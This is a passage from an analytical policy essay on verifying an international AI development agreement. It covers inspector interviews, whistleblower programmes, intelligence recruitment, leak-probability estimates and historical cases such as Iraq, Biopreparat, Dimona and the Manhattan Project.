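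To protect secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of questions agreed in advance. Interviewers could ask an AI expert where she worked last spring, who approved her computing time and who else was on the team, without needing to ask how she chose the training data. Even these questions might reveal too much about a military laboratory. Harack and colleagues note that the location of an important person's workplace can itself be a security matter.

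Interviewers would compare an expert's answers with records and with the answers of colleagues they had questioned separately. If she says she spent the spring filtering medical text, her teammates should remember the project and the work should appear in the computing cluster's logs. Honest people remember things differently, so small differences between accounts are normal, and accounts that match word for word would be suspicious.

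Inspectors should bring their own interpreters to interviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host state to arrange interpretation when interviews need it, which gives that state's officials some control over what inspectors hear. In Iraq, UN inspectors had constant trouble finding interpreters who understood both the technology and the local jargon, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*.

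If a state refuses an interview under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the consequences come slowly. The inspectors finish their report within ten days, and the state can add comments. If the state didn't cooperate as required, the head of the organisation asks it to explain, and informs the member states on the Executive Council if doubts remain. An AI agreement could set a deadline of a few days for making the person available, since a covert project could use a longer delay to move people and chips.

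### What interviews found in Iraq in the 1990s

Iraq is the best-documented case of inspectors questioning the scientists of a government that was lying to them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The Council sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to check the chemical, biological and missile work, while the IAEA checked the nuclear work. UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

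Iraq at first admitted only to laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), interviews with scientists and technicians helped inspectors identify gaps in this account. Inspectors also used purchase records, documents, defectors' accounts and chemical traces. In 1996 Iraq admitted that it had produced 3.9 tonnes of VX.

The biological programme stayed hidden for longer. Iraq declared a single research site in 1991 and hid its main production plant, Al Hakam, behind a cover story about vaccines and protein made by microbes. Inspectors visited the plant every year from 1991 to 1994. They noticed its air defences and bunker-like buildings, and doubted that producing the protein made economic sense, but they found no proof of weapons work.

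Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, after inspectors obtained records of large, unexplained imports of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industry, defected that August, and Iraq then admitted that it had also used two civilian sites. One was a vaccine plant that inspectors had been visiting since 1991 and had judged legitimate.

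UNMOVIC concluded that deception can influence interviews with staff. Iraqi scientists kept up the cover story about their biological program for four years, but they couldn't alter the records of foreign suppliers. This suggests that an interviewer with invoices for chips or cooling equipment has a much better chance of uncovering a secret AI project than one who can only ask whether it exists.

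### The private interviews of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 with much stronger rights. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* let them interview anyone they wanted without Iraqi officials present, in a place of their choice inside or outside Iraq. They could also help interviewees and their families leave the country.

The first interview took place that December. IAEA inspectors visiting Baghdad Technical University asked for a particular scientist, who agreed to a long conversation apart from the rest of the inspection (UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* (2002)).

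In late January 2003, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that his inspectors had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews and that none had accepted. By 18 February, Reuters reported, UNMOVIC had held only three private interviews without a tape recorder, all on 6 and 7 February. Others had insisted on conditions. A scientist might want a recording to prove to his government that he had said nothing disloyal, but he would also say less because his government could hear it.

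The Iraqi government had reportedly discouraged scientists from talking in private but relented by mid-February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. In early March, Blix said that 38 people had been asked for interviews and ten had been interviewed on UNMOVIC's terms. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes three of these interviews, two lasting about two and a half hours and one about four.

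The IAEA did somewhat better. Iraq gave it an updated list of 430 key technical staff from the old nuclear programme, with their current workplaces, which the agency thought covered the great majority of the essential people. It interviewed 17 of them at places it chose, according to a report quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry. At first they refused to come without an Iraqi observer, then came alone but asked for a recording, and in the end two spoke in private without a tape. The agency said most of the interviews were a significant help.

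Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said Iraq had named about 400 people from its chemical, biological and missile programmes, while UN inspectors knew of more than 3,500 from earlier interviews and documents. Inspectors could tell how incomplete Iraq's list was only because they had spent most of the 1990s collecting names.

The UN inspectors didn't interview any Iraqi scientists abroad. *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), citing the *Washington Post*, reported that Iraq effectively ruled out such interviews in January 2003. Blix was also wary of the idea and said the UN was not a defection agency. He planned to request some interviews abroad in March, but the inspectors left before the invasion that month. Taking families along wouldn't have entirely removed the pressure on scientists, because a scientist who left with his wife and children might still have had parents and brothers in Baghdad.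 An AI agreement would also need explicit exceptions to China's travel controls on executives' families.

After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. So the scientists who denied in 2003 that Iraq had such weapons had mostly been telling the truth. But the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, had told the Security Council that February that Iraq was threatening its scientists to stop them talking, and cited this as part of the evidence that it was hiding weapons.

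The governments that took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons were wrong, but Iraq had made this mistake easy. UNMOVIC writes that Iraq's earlier lies made it almost impossible for the country to provide convincing evidence later.

### The IAEA's requests to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

In Iran, the refusal of an interview was more informative. The IAEA asked to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh about the Physics Research Centre, an institute with military links that he had once headed, and Iran refused. The Security Council noted the request and the refusal in his entry when it put him on its sanctions list in March 2007.

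In early 2006 Iran let inspectors meet another former head of the centre, a university professor. But the IAEA never interviewed Fakhrizadeh, who was killed in 2020. The agency's standard agreements with states don't give it an explicit right to interview named individuals, so it depended on Iran's consent. Iran first refused several years before the killings of 2010 to 2012, so fear of assassination doesn't explain that refusal.

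The IAEA could not interview the person who could probably have explained the most, so it relied on documents, purchase records, other interviews and intelligence from member states. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003. The refusal was consistent with that conclusion, but the evidence for it came from the other sources.

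### How many interviews would expose a project

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a covert project has taken 100 of the 5,000 experts on a list. If inspectors interview 150 people chosen at random from the list, they should expect to meet about three participants, and their chance of meeting at least one is about 95 per cent.

Inspectors may interview a participant without exposing the project. If each interview with a participant has only a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, because the participants are loyal and well coached, the chance that at least one interview does so is about 14 per cent. Each of the 150 people has a 0.1 per cent chance (2 per cent times 5 per cent) of being a participant who gives the project away, so the chance that none of them does is about 0.999¹⁵⁰, or 86 per cent.

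| Whom inspectors interview | Chance of meeting a participant | Chance of exposing the project |
|---|---|---|
| 150 at random, with all 100 participants on the list | 95% | 14% |
| 150 at random, with only 20 participants on the list | 46% | 3% |
| 150 at random, with no participants on the list | 0% | 0% |
| 150 people with no visible occupation, with all 100 on the list | Almost 100% | 78% |

The last row uses the warning sign from the earlier register example, which flags 60 per cent of diverted experts and 5 per cent of the others. On this list it would flag 305 people. Inspectors who chose their 150 interviewees from that group would meet about 30 participants instead of three. Choosing the right people therefore helps far more than modestly increasing the number of random interviews, since even a 50 per cent chance would require about 690 random interviews.

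Honest experts can also arouse suspicion. If 2 per cent of those in the random sample gave a confused or contradictory account, inspectors would have about three false leads, compared with an average of only 0.15 real leads from the three participants.

The calculation also assumes that each interview has an independent chance of success, but participants would share a cover story. A good story might hold up in all the interviews. If the story had a flaw, the first good interviewer might find it, and inspectors could then use it when questioning the other participants.

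Staff time is less of a problem. If one team held two interviews a day, each about as long as those reported in Iraq, it could finish 150 in 75 working days. At that rate, ten teams could interview all 5,000 experts in a year.

### Lie detectors and signed statements

Inspectors could try to improve on the 5 per cent with a polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, found that polygraph tests about a specific incident could detect lies well above chance, but far from perfectly. The council expected screening to be less accurate, because the examiner doesn't know what the person may have done and has to ask general questions.

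The council illustrated the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. Setting it to protect the innocent would reduce that number to 39, but eight spies would pass. The council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in security screening. It also warned that people might learn to beat the test. A government running a covert project could train its staff to do so.

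At the stricter setting, the 150 random interviews would produce about 26 failed tests, only two or three of them from participants. The same number of interviews in an honest state would produce about 24 failed tests.

In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer studies of the most common form of polygraph test. They found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the council's conclusions still held.

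Holding back evidence looks more promising. In a 2006 experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, Swedish police trainees questioned students, some of whom had taken a wallet in a staged theft. Trainees who had learned to withhold the evidence until the student had given a full account correctly judged whether the student was lying 85 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the other trainees. Inspectors shouldn't expect the same success with experts, whom an intelligence agency may have spent months preparing. They would also need evidence to hold back, such as a travel record that could contradict the expert's account.

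Scher suggests sponsoring research into better lie detection and thinks even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing it because it could be abused. They have the better argument, since a government with a reliable lie detector could use it on its own staff to find anyone thinking of reporting a covert project.

Scher proposes that employees sign statements vouching that their organisation does no restricted research. These would be a cheaper aid to interviewers, giving them a definite claim to ask about. They could ask a signatory how she knew the claim was true, what she had checked and whether anyone had told her to sign.

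It matters who chooses the signatories. Suppose that 20 of a laboratory's 200 employees know about secret work there. If inspectors choose five signatories at random, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them knows about it. If the employer chooses, it can find five people who know nothing about the work and will sign in good faith, so their statements would be worthless to the inspectors.

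### Can a state simply withhold the witnesses?

Harack and colleagues doubt that interviews would work when the stakes are high. Interviews are useful only if the people questioned know about a violation and want to reveal it, and a state can usually keep most of those people away from inspectors and make sure that the others who know are loyal. An agreement could oblige everyone to tell the truth, but inspectors would have no particular reason to believe them. Harack and colleagues also expect states to reject any thorough interview scheme, because someone might let slip a military secret. They think interviews could work well when the stakes are low and a state has little reason to go to extraordinary lengths to deceive.

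Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because a large staff may struggle to tell the same lie convincingly. Withholding people from interviews could also count against a state. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself.

Inspectors would find it hard to notice a few missing experts. In the random sample of 150, the state would need to withhold only about three people. If 5 per cent of honest experts were ill, abroad or otherwise unavailable, about ten people would be missing instead of seven or eight. But inspectors could keep asking to interview them. Honest experts would recover or come home, while the state would have to keep making excuses for the others or bring them back for questioning. Each return would interrupt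 the secret work and give inspectors another account to compare.

An outright refusal by the government is easier to see but, as Iraq showed, harder to interpret. It is stronger evidence of cheating if honest states rarely refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse a given request 80 per cent of the time. If honest states refuse 40 per cent of the time, because the questions threaten real secrets, a refusal raises the chance of cheating only to 18 per cent. If honest states refuse 10 per cent of the time, it rises to 47 per cent.

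Limits on interviews reduce what inspectors can learn from them, but could also make a government's refusal more informative. An honest government has good reasons to refuse a private interview abroad with no limits on the questions, but little reason to refuse an hour of agreed questions about where an expert works and with whom, while its own official watches from outside the room. An agreement could start with the short interview and reserve the private one for experts whose answers conflict with the records.

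## Insiders who report a covert project and agencies that seek them out

An interviewer has to find someone who knows about a covert project and then get her to admit it. This is much easier if she already wants to tell someone. She might report the project to inspectors or a newspaper. Otherwise, an intelligence agency might recruit her as a source or intercept what she tells others.

Insider reporting and agency recruitment overlap, because many good spies volunteer. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists who passed American atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, both approached the Soviets first. A researcher with doubts about a secret AI project might do the same, whether or not a hotline existed.

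### Who would know enough to report

Baker and colleagues list the people who would know something about an undeclared computing site: the researchers, the officials who ordered the work, the crews who built and maintain the site, its guards, the suppliers of its chips and electricity, and the staff who handle its contracts and accounts. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater, but it might then have to hire one of the few companies that can build underwater data centres.

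Most insiders would know only a small part of the project. An electrician might know that a warehouse uses as much power as a small town and that guards take his phone at the door. These facts matter only if the government has left the warehouse off its declaration, and he has no way to know whether it has.

A state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices built into AI chips would probably need specialists in hardware security, and there are few of them. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200, including graduate students, and that the handful of groups who are very good at attacking hardware know each other. Another put the number of serious researchers in Europe at 200 or more. Inspectors could plausibly give most of the leading specialists a private chance to report cheating.

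### How a reporting programme could work

Baker and colleagues propose a formal programme that the monitored state agrees to in advance. They think governments may accept this more readily than spying, because everyone can see the rules.

The process starts by showing employees what their employer has declared. The employer puts its declaration on a single computer, including its training code and how it divides computing time among projects. An employee reads the parts that concern her own work, while a representative of each side sits in the room but can't see her screen. If she knows of a large training run that is missing, she can report that specific omission. Inspectors keep only a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that lets them check that the employer declared the same thing elsewhere.

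An insider also needs somewhere safe to report a covert project. Encrypted messaging isn't enough, because a camera over her desk or a tampered laptop could capture the message before she sends it. Inspectors would therefore secure a building near her office, and the employer would regularly send all its relevant staff there. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower from a long visit.

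The two sides would agree beforehand on what an insider may disclose. She could describe the violation and say where to look for evidence, but couldn't hand over models, data or code. They would also agree on the inspectors' questions, so that she could tell her employer if an inspector pressed her for trade secrets.

A company such as TSMC could not practically send every employee to meet inspectors, but it could send its experts. If 5,000 experts each visited for half an hour every three months, inspectors would see 80 people per working day. Five rooms would be enough if all the experts worked in one city.

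The obvious weakness is that a covert project wouldn't send its staff. Baker and colleagues expect some employers to send an incomplete group or even impostors. Inspectors could compare the visitors with published author lists and test whether they knew their supposed jobs, and the impostors might report the deception. But a secret laboratory has no declared staff to send, so the visits would mainly reach people with declared jobs who knew something about the secret project, such as a recruiter, a part-time participant or a colleague of someone who left suddenly.

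A register would help because inspectors could also invite listed experts to interviews if they had left their declared employers. Someone from a covert project who accepted would get half an hour alone with a person outside her government's control, perhaps for the only time that year.

Baker and colleagues admit that a state might still defeat the programme by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them very little. Scher suggests that national leaders could publicly encourage reporting and declare secret AI work a serious offence, even for people acting under orders. He cites a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter, which produced nearly 700 pages of reports on illegal or doubtful operations. But Schlesinger wanted those reports, whereas a leader who had approved a covert project could publicly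 call for reporting and let his staff understand that he didn't mean it.

### Rewards and asylum

Scher would copy the reward scheme of the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When someone's information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. It has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

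In the 2026 financial year the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers, an average of about $2.4 million each, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The total was up from about $60 million the year before but far below the roughly $600 million awarded in 2023.

The SEC received about 26,000 tips in 2026. In 2025 it received about 27,000, of which about 12,000 came from two people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A hotline for secret AI projects would presumably also attract people who each submit thousands of tips.

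Whistleblowers on a covert national project couldn't be rewarded with a percentage of a fine, because the government running the project wouldn't pay one. SEC whistleblowers sometimes go unpaid for a similar reason. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower identified key witnesses and saved investigators a great deal of time, but received nothing because the SEC hadn't collected any money. The parties to an AI agreement would instead have to set up a fund and promise fixed sums. These would need to exceed $2.4 million, which might be less than a year's pay for a leading researcher.

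Baker and colleagues would pay only after inspectors had independently confirmed an allegation, to discourage people from inventing violations. The SEC's other conditions suit AI less well. In 2025 it reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and eight because the whistleblower had waited too long to report. The best witnesses to a covert project would all have taken part, and many would have hesitated for months. An AI scheme should promise them immunity and the full reward.

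Money is little use to a whistleblower who ends up in prison. In 2016, Chinese state media reported that a court had sentenced to death Huang Yu, a computer technician who had sold documents from a cryptography institute to foreign spies. His wife and brother-in-law, who also had access to secret material, went to prison. Scher therefore suggests guaranteeing asylum to a whistleblower's family as well.

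The family would have to leave the country first. China's recent travel rules for the spouses and children of some AI executives would make that harder, and a family whose members all applied to travel at once would attract attention. An agreement could require states to let listed experts and their families leave, but a government with a covert project would have a strong reason to find an exception. Asylum would probably help most when the whole family was already abroad.

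### The AI whistleblower laws of late 2026

In most places, an employee who reports a danger at an AI company relies on general whistleblower laws, which usually protect people who report illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that these laws didn't help the 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who complained publicly in 2024, because the risks that worried them weren't illegal. An agreement would partly close this gap by making restricted research a crime.

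A California law in force since January 2026 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection from punishment covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who keeps a cluster running may not be protected.

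The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but the act doesn't apply to AI systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The United States has no federal equivalent yet. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

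Congress might also weaken the state rules. One proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to the office of one of its sponsors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It isn't clear whether California's protection for employees would survive.

These laws would do little for someone inside a secret state programme. They mostly protect her job, while her government could prosecute her for revealing state secrets. They also direct her to report to domestic authorities, which in this case answer to the government that is breaking the agreement. American intelligence staff can go to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but they can't lawfully give classified information to a foreign inspector.

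The parties could agree to change their laws so that anyone may report a violation to the international body. An American whistleblower would then have a much better chance than a Chinese one of persuading a court to protect her, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Such a treaty clause would therefore probably make an American covert project easier to expose than a Chinese one, and American negotiators are likely to notice this.

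### How an agency would use a register

Intelligence agencies can seek out insiders without the monitored state's permission, but they have to know where to look. A register could narrow the search to a few suspicious teams, which total about 200 people in the earlier hypothetical example.

An intelligence agency would look for people who knew the missing experts, such as a former supervisor in Canada or a brother who complains that nobody can say where his sister works. It could also check whether several of the experts had phoned the same new number or travelled to the same town, and look for payments to new staff.

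Payments are a better clue to a covert project when it recruits abroad. Paying 150 people $500,000 each would cost $75 million a year, which a large state could hide in its defence budget and pay through domestic banks. But a signing bonus sent to an engineer in the Netherlands would pass through banks that Western agencies can more easily examine.

Some AI researchers may be unusually willing to talk. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, observes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the agency's own journal, that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work. An appeal to help the West beat China may work on some of them. Others think the danger from AI makes that rivalry trivial, and Mulligan would tell them that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed carefully. A covert project that broke a safety agreement would give researchers worried about that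 danger a more concrete reason to help.

Intelligence officers also have to understand what insiders tell them. Mulligan doubts that most officers would notice if someone mentioned extreme ultraviolet lithography at a party. He recommends basic AI training for all of them. A register could supplement that training by helping an officer in Singapore, for example, identify someone who used to run pretraining.

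Meeting sources in China is dangerous. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Mulligan expects surveillance to become more effective, because AI can search years of camera footage for two people who keep visiting the same spot. A register would also help China's counterintelligence officers, who would know whom foreign agencies were likely to approach because their own government had supplied the names. They could watch those people closely, or order a few of them to accept recruitment and pass on false information.

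Agencies also encounter people who invent secrets for money. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, codenamed Curveball, claimed to have worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to justify the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted making it up. Mulligan warns that AI makes such lies easier to produce, including fake organisation charts and photographs. A dishonest AI engineer could describe a plausible secret laboratory by drawing on his experience of a lawful one.

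Mulligan would not turn volunteers away, since many of the most valuable sources walked into an embassy. Officers could ask for details they can check without the source, such as the building's location and the company that installed its cooling.

Scher also describes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project and see who accepts. These would work better against private groups than against governments. An engineer might suspect that a stranger's generous offer was a sting, but her own government could prove its offer was genuine by inviting her to a ministry.

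### Why agencies may keep quiet

An agency that discovers a covert project may decide not to tell the inspectors. A government often wants to expose a violation, but the evidence may reveal how it found out. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma in their 2019 article of that name. If an American official announces a fact that only twelve people in a Chinese laboratory knew, Chinese security officers can narrow their search for the source to those twelve people.

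Carnegie and Carson argue that international bodies can ease the problem by receiving and protecting secret evidence. They found that when the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Other changes in those years, including the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, may also have contributed to these results. But the claim about sharing is plausible, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

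The draft treaty would make the dilemma worse because it requires its technical body to share everything with both the US and Chinese governments. If an American agency gave the body a report from a source in Shanghai, the Chinese government would receive it too. The treaty needs an exception for this kind of evidence.

Keeping sources secret makes it harder for the accused state, which may be innocent, to answer the evidence against it. In 2008 the IAEA questioned Iran about documents that other governments had supplied, but it didn't have permission to give Iran copies of all of them. Iran called the documents forgeries. Secrecy can also stop allies from checking a source. German intelligence didn't let the CIA question the Iraqi informant known as Curveball directly until 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq.

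A government can sometimes use a source's information without revealing the source. In early 1993, American officials showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. A source could similarly tell an agency where to point a satellite, and the agency could share only the picture. Inspectors could also visit five data centres on the same day to hide which one interested them. This works less well for a small research group, because a photograph of an ordinary office block would not be evidence of a covert project.

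### Three secret programmes and how outsiders learned of them

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest historical parallel to a covert AI project. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, but secretly kept developing biological weapons. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug institutes. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people.

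Western governments had some clues. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some American scientists believed this explanation. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. He described a far larger programme than Western agencies had imagined. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

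Both men were senior enough to describe the whole programme, which most of the 60,000 couldn't have done. Pasechnik also needed a foreign trip, and a government that required approval for travel might not have let him go. After he talked, Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Moscow but said little in public for some time, partly to avoid damaging their relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Under an AI agreement, other countries might likewise not hear about a violation until the two main powers had finished discussing it.

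Mordechai Vanunu was much more junior. He worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985, secretly took about 60 photographs there, and gave them to The Sunday Times. He said the centre had about 2,700 staff, of whom 150 could enter the underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs. Other governments had known about the reactor since 1960, and American scientists visited several times in the 1960s without finding the plant.

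The newspaper had nuclear experts check Vanunu's account before publishing it in October 1986. By then an Israeli agent had lured him from London to Rome, where others drugged him and shipped him to Israel. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel hadn't joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he wasn't exposing a breach of it, but his treatment shows what a participant in a covert AI project might expect for reporting it.

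The Manhattan Project, America's wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. The army investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, yet neither Germany nor Japan seems to have discovered how far the project had got. But the Soviet Union had at least four sources, including Fuchs and Hall, at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

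| Programme | People | Time before an insider's account got out | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 60,000 | 14 years after the treaty came into force | Britain, then the United States |
| Israel's plutonium plant | About 2,700 on site, 150 with access | About 28 years after building began at Dimona | The public |
| Manhattan Project | About 130,000 at its peak | Almost none | The Soviet Union |
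| Manhattan Project | The same people | Not before the bomb was used | Germany and Japan |

The Manhattan Project, the biggest programme, leaked the fastest, but it was also the best hidden from Germany and Japan. Soviet intelligence had committed communists to work with, while Germany and Japan had few sympathisers among the project's scientists. The United States and China should therefore consider how many of a covert project's staff would sympathise with them, as well as the total number of staff.

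The comparison also leaves out every programme that nobody has exposed, so it probably makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. South Africa's nuclear weapons programme came close to never being exposed. It built six bombs with about 1,000 people in total. Other countries had strong suspicions, but South Africa did not confirm that the bombs had existed until 1993, after it had dismantled them. If its president had kept silent, historians might still be arguing about whether it ever had any.

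### The chance that someone talks

A simple formula gives the chance of at least one leak. Suppose each person has a probability *p* of leaking in any year. The chance that she stays silent for a year is 1 − *p*. If *N* people act independently for *t* years, the chance that all of them stay silent throughout is (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

The result depends heavily on *p*, as these figures for a three-year project show.

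| Chance that one person leaks in a year | 300 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (an assumption) | 59% | 14% |
| 0.000245 (Grimes's highest estimate) | 20% | 4% |
| 0.000004 (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.4% | 0.06% |

The two lower rates come from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) by the physicist David Robert Grimes. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon collapse. He took three real secrets that had come out and assumed that each had a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. He then calculated *p* from the number of people involved and the number of years the secret had lasted.

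One of the secrets was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's collection of data from internet companies, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes counted 30,000 people over about six years, which gave a rate of 0.000004. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same rate. A scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI involved only about 500 people and gave a rate 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest rate, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, and still found that a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people would almost certainly have come out within four years.

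Critics, including the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, have objected to his choice of cases. The figure of 30,000 is roughly the agency's whole workforce, most of whom knew nothing about PRISM. The Tuskegee researchers published papers about their study, so it was hardly a secret in the usual sense. All three cases were exposed, so the sample leaves out secrets that people kept successfully. His equation, which differs slightly from the one above, also gives odd results for large groups. Even if everyone on Earth knew a secret, it would give only a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year.

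The Manhattan Project's leak rate depends on which staff and which leaks one counts. Four Soviet sources among 130,000 people over three years is about one per 100,000 people per year. But Los Alamos had very roughly 2,000 staff on average over its two wartime years, so four sources there is one per 1,000 people per year, which matches the assumed rate in the table. Counting cases of loose talk instead gives a rate for the whole project several times higher than the Los Alamos rate, but those leaks didn't help Germany or Japan.

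A covert AI project could differ from all of these. Its government would pick loyal people and watch them, which would lower *p*. Large rewards, safe places to report, and a belief among researchers that the work could kill everyone would raise *p*. Nobody has observed a project with this combination of factors, so no known value of *p* applies.

The staff also would not act independently. Suppose inspectors think the staff are equally likely to be completely loyal, with *p* at zero, or somewhat disaffected, with *p* at 0.002. The average *p* is still 0.001, but the chance of a leak from 300 people over three years falls from 59 to 42 per cent, because in half of the cases nobody will ever talk.

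A leak also has to reach someone who believes it and can act on it. If half of all leaks did, the effective rate would fall from 0.001 to 0.0005, and the 59 per cent would fall to about 36 per cent.

The formula is more useful for comparing projects than for predicting whether one will leak. When *p* is very small, the chance of a leak is nearly proportional to the number of people who know the secret, so a government that halves its staff roughly halves the risk. Mulligan accepts that human sources become less valuable overall as fewer people have access to secrets, and automation could reduce that number further.

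## How a covert project could need or show fewer known experts

Registers, interviews and insider reports all work better when a covert project needs many experts and the verifying side knows who they are. A government could try to use fewer experts, or experts nobody is watching. Most ways of doing this would make the project slower, less skilled or riskier, but automation might eventually let the government avoid these drawbacks.

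### Small teams, cover posts and new faces

The simplest way to avoid notice is to involve only a few well-vetted people and watch them closely, as Baker and colleagues warn.

A small team has fewer people who might talk, but it takes longer. In the earlier formula, the chance of a leak depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. If a project takes 900 person-years, 300 people working for three years and 100 people working for nine have the same 59 per cent chance of a leak, if they are equally loyal. A small team would probably do somewhat better, because it spends less time on coordination and can choose its members more carefully. But inspectors would have nine years to find its chips instead of three, and the team might have only one person who knows how to rescue a failing training run.

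An expert could also keep a lawful job as cover and do secret work part-time. The register would show nothing unusual, but the project would need more people. If each could spare two days a week, the project would need 375 of them to replace 150 full-time staff. At the leak rate assumed above, the chance of a leak over three years would rise from 36 to 68 per cent.

Scher suggests using the methods companies use to catch employees with a secret second job, such as checking network activity and door-entry logs. High-risk researchers might also have to work in secure rooms without personal devices. Inspectors could compare an organisation's records with its product releases, and question a laboratory that claims 200 full-time staff but produces very little. A government could order the laboratory to falsify its logs, but faking a product that customers use would be harder.

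New trainees, like the graduates in the Shenzhen lithography project, are a problem for any register. They need time, chips to learn on, and preferably experienced teachers, who should already be on the register. Inspectors would therefore do better to watch the teachers closely than to try to list every talented student. This approach gets harder as an agreement ages, because after ten years many listed experts would have retired or forgotten some of what they knew, while people trained in secret would have recent experience.

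AI models could replace some of the experts who would otherwise train newcomers. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), several teams that held office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that newcomers could manage with less of their colleagues' time, but those researchers were already skilled, so it doesn't show that a novice could learn to run a large cluster from a chatbot.

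False identities, which the Shenzhen project also used, make it harder to connect an expert with a suspicious site, although former colleagues may still recognise her. Her departure is still visible because her real name disappears from her old employer's staff list. Interviewers could ask to see the missing expert in person and compare her with old photographs.

Starting work before the agreement is the easiest of these methods because the work is lawful at the time. A government that expected a halt could move people into a secret laboratory a year before it. A register that started on the day of signing would never show them as missing. Inspectors should therefore compile the register from several years of earlier papers, patents and employment records, and ask each state to account for the people named in them. They would still miss anyone who had never appeared in those records.

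An early start would also give the government time to hide chips and keep copies of the best AI models. Those copies become more valuable as models get better at AI research.

### How much AI research AI systems now do

AI companies increasingly use agents, AI models that carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing code, running an experiment and correcting mistakes. If agents can do most of what experts do, a covert project will need far fewer experts.

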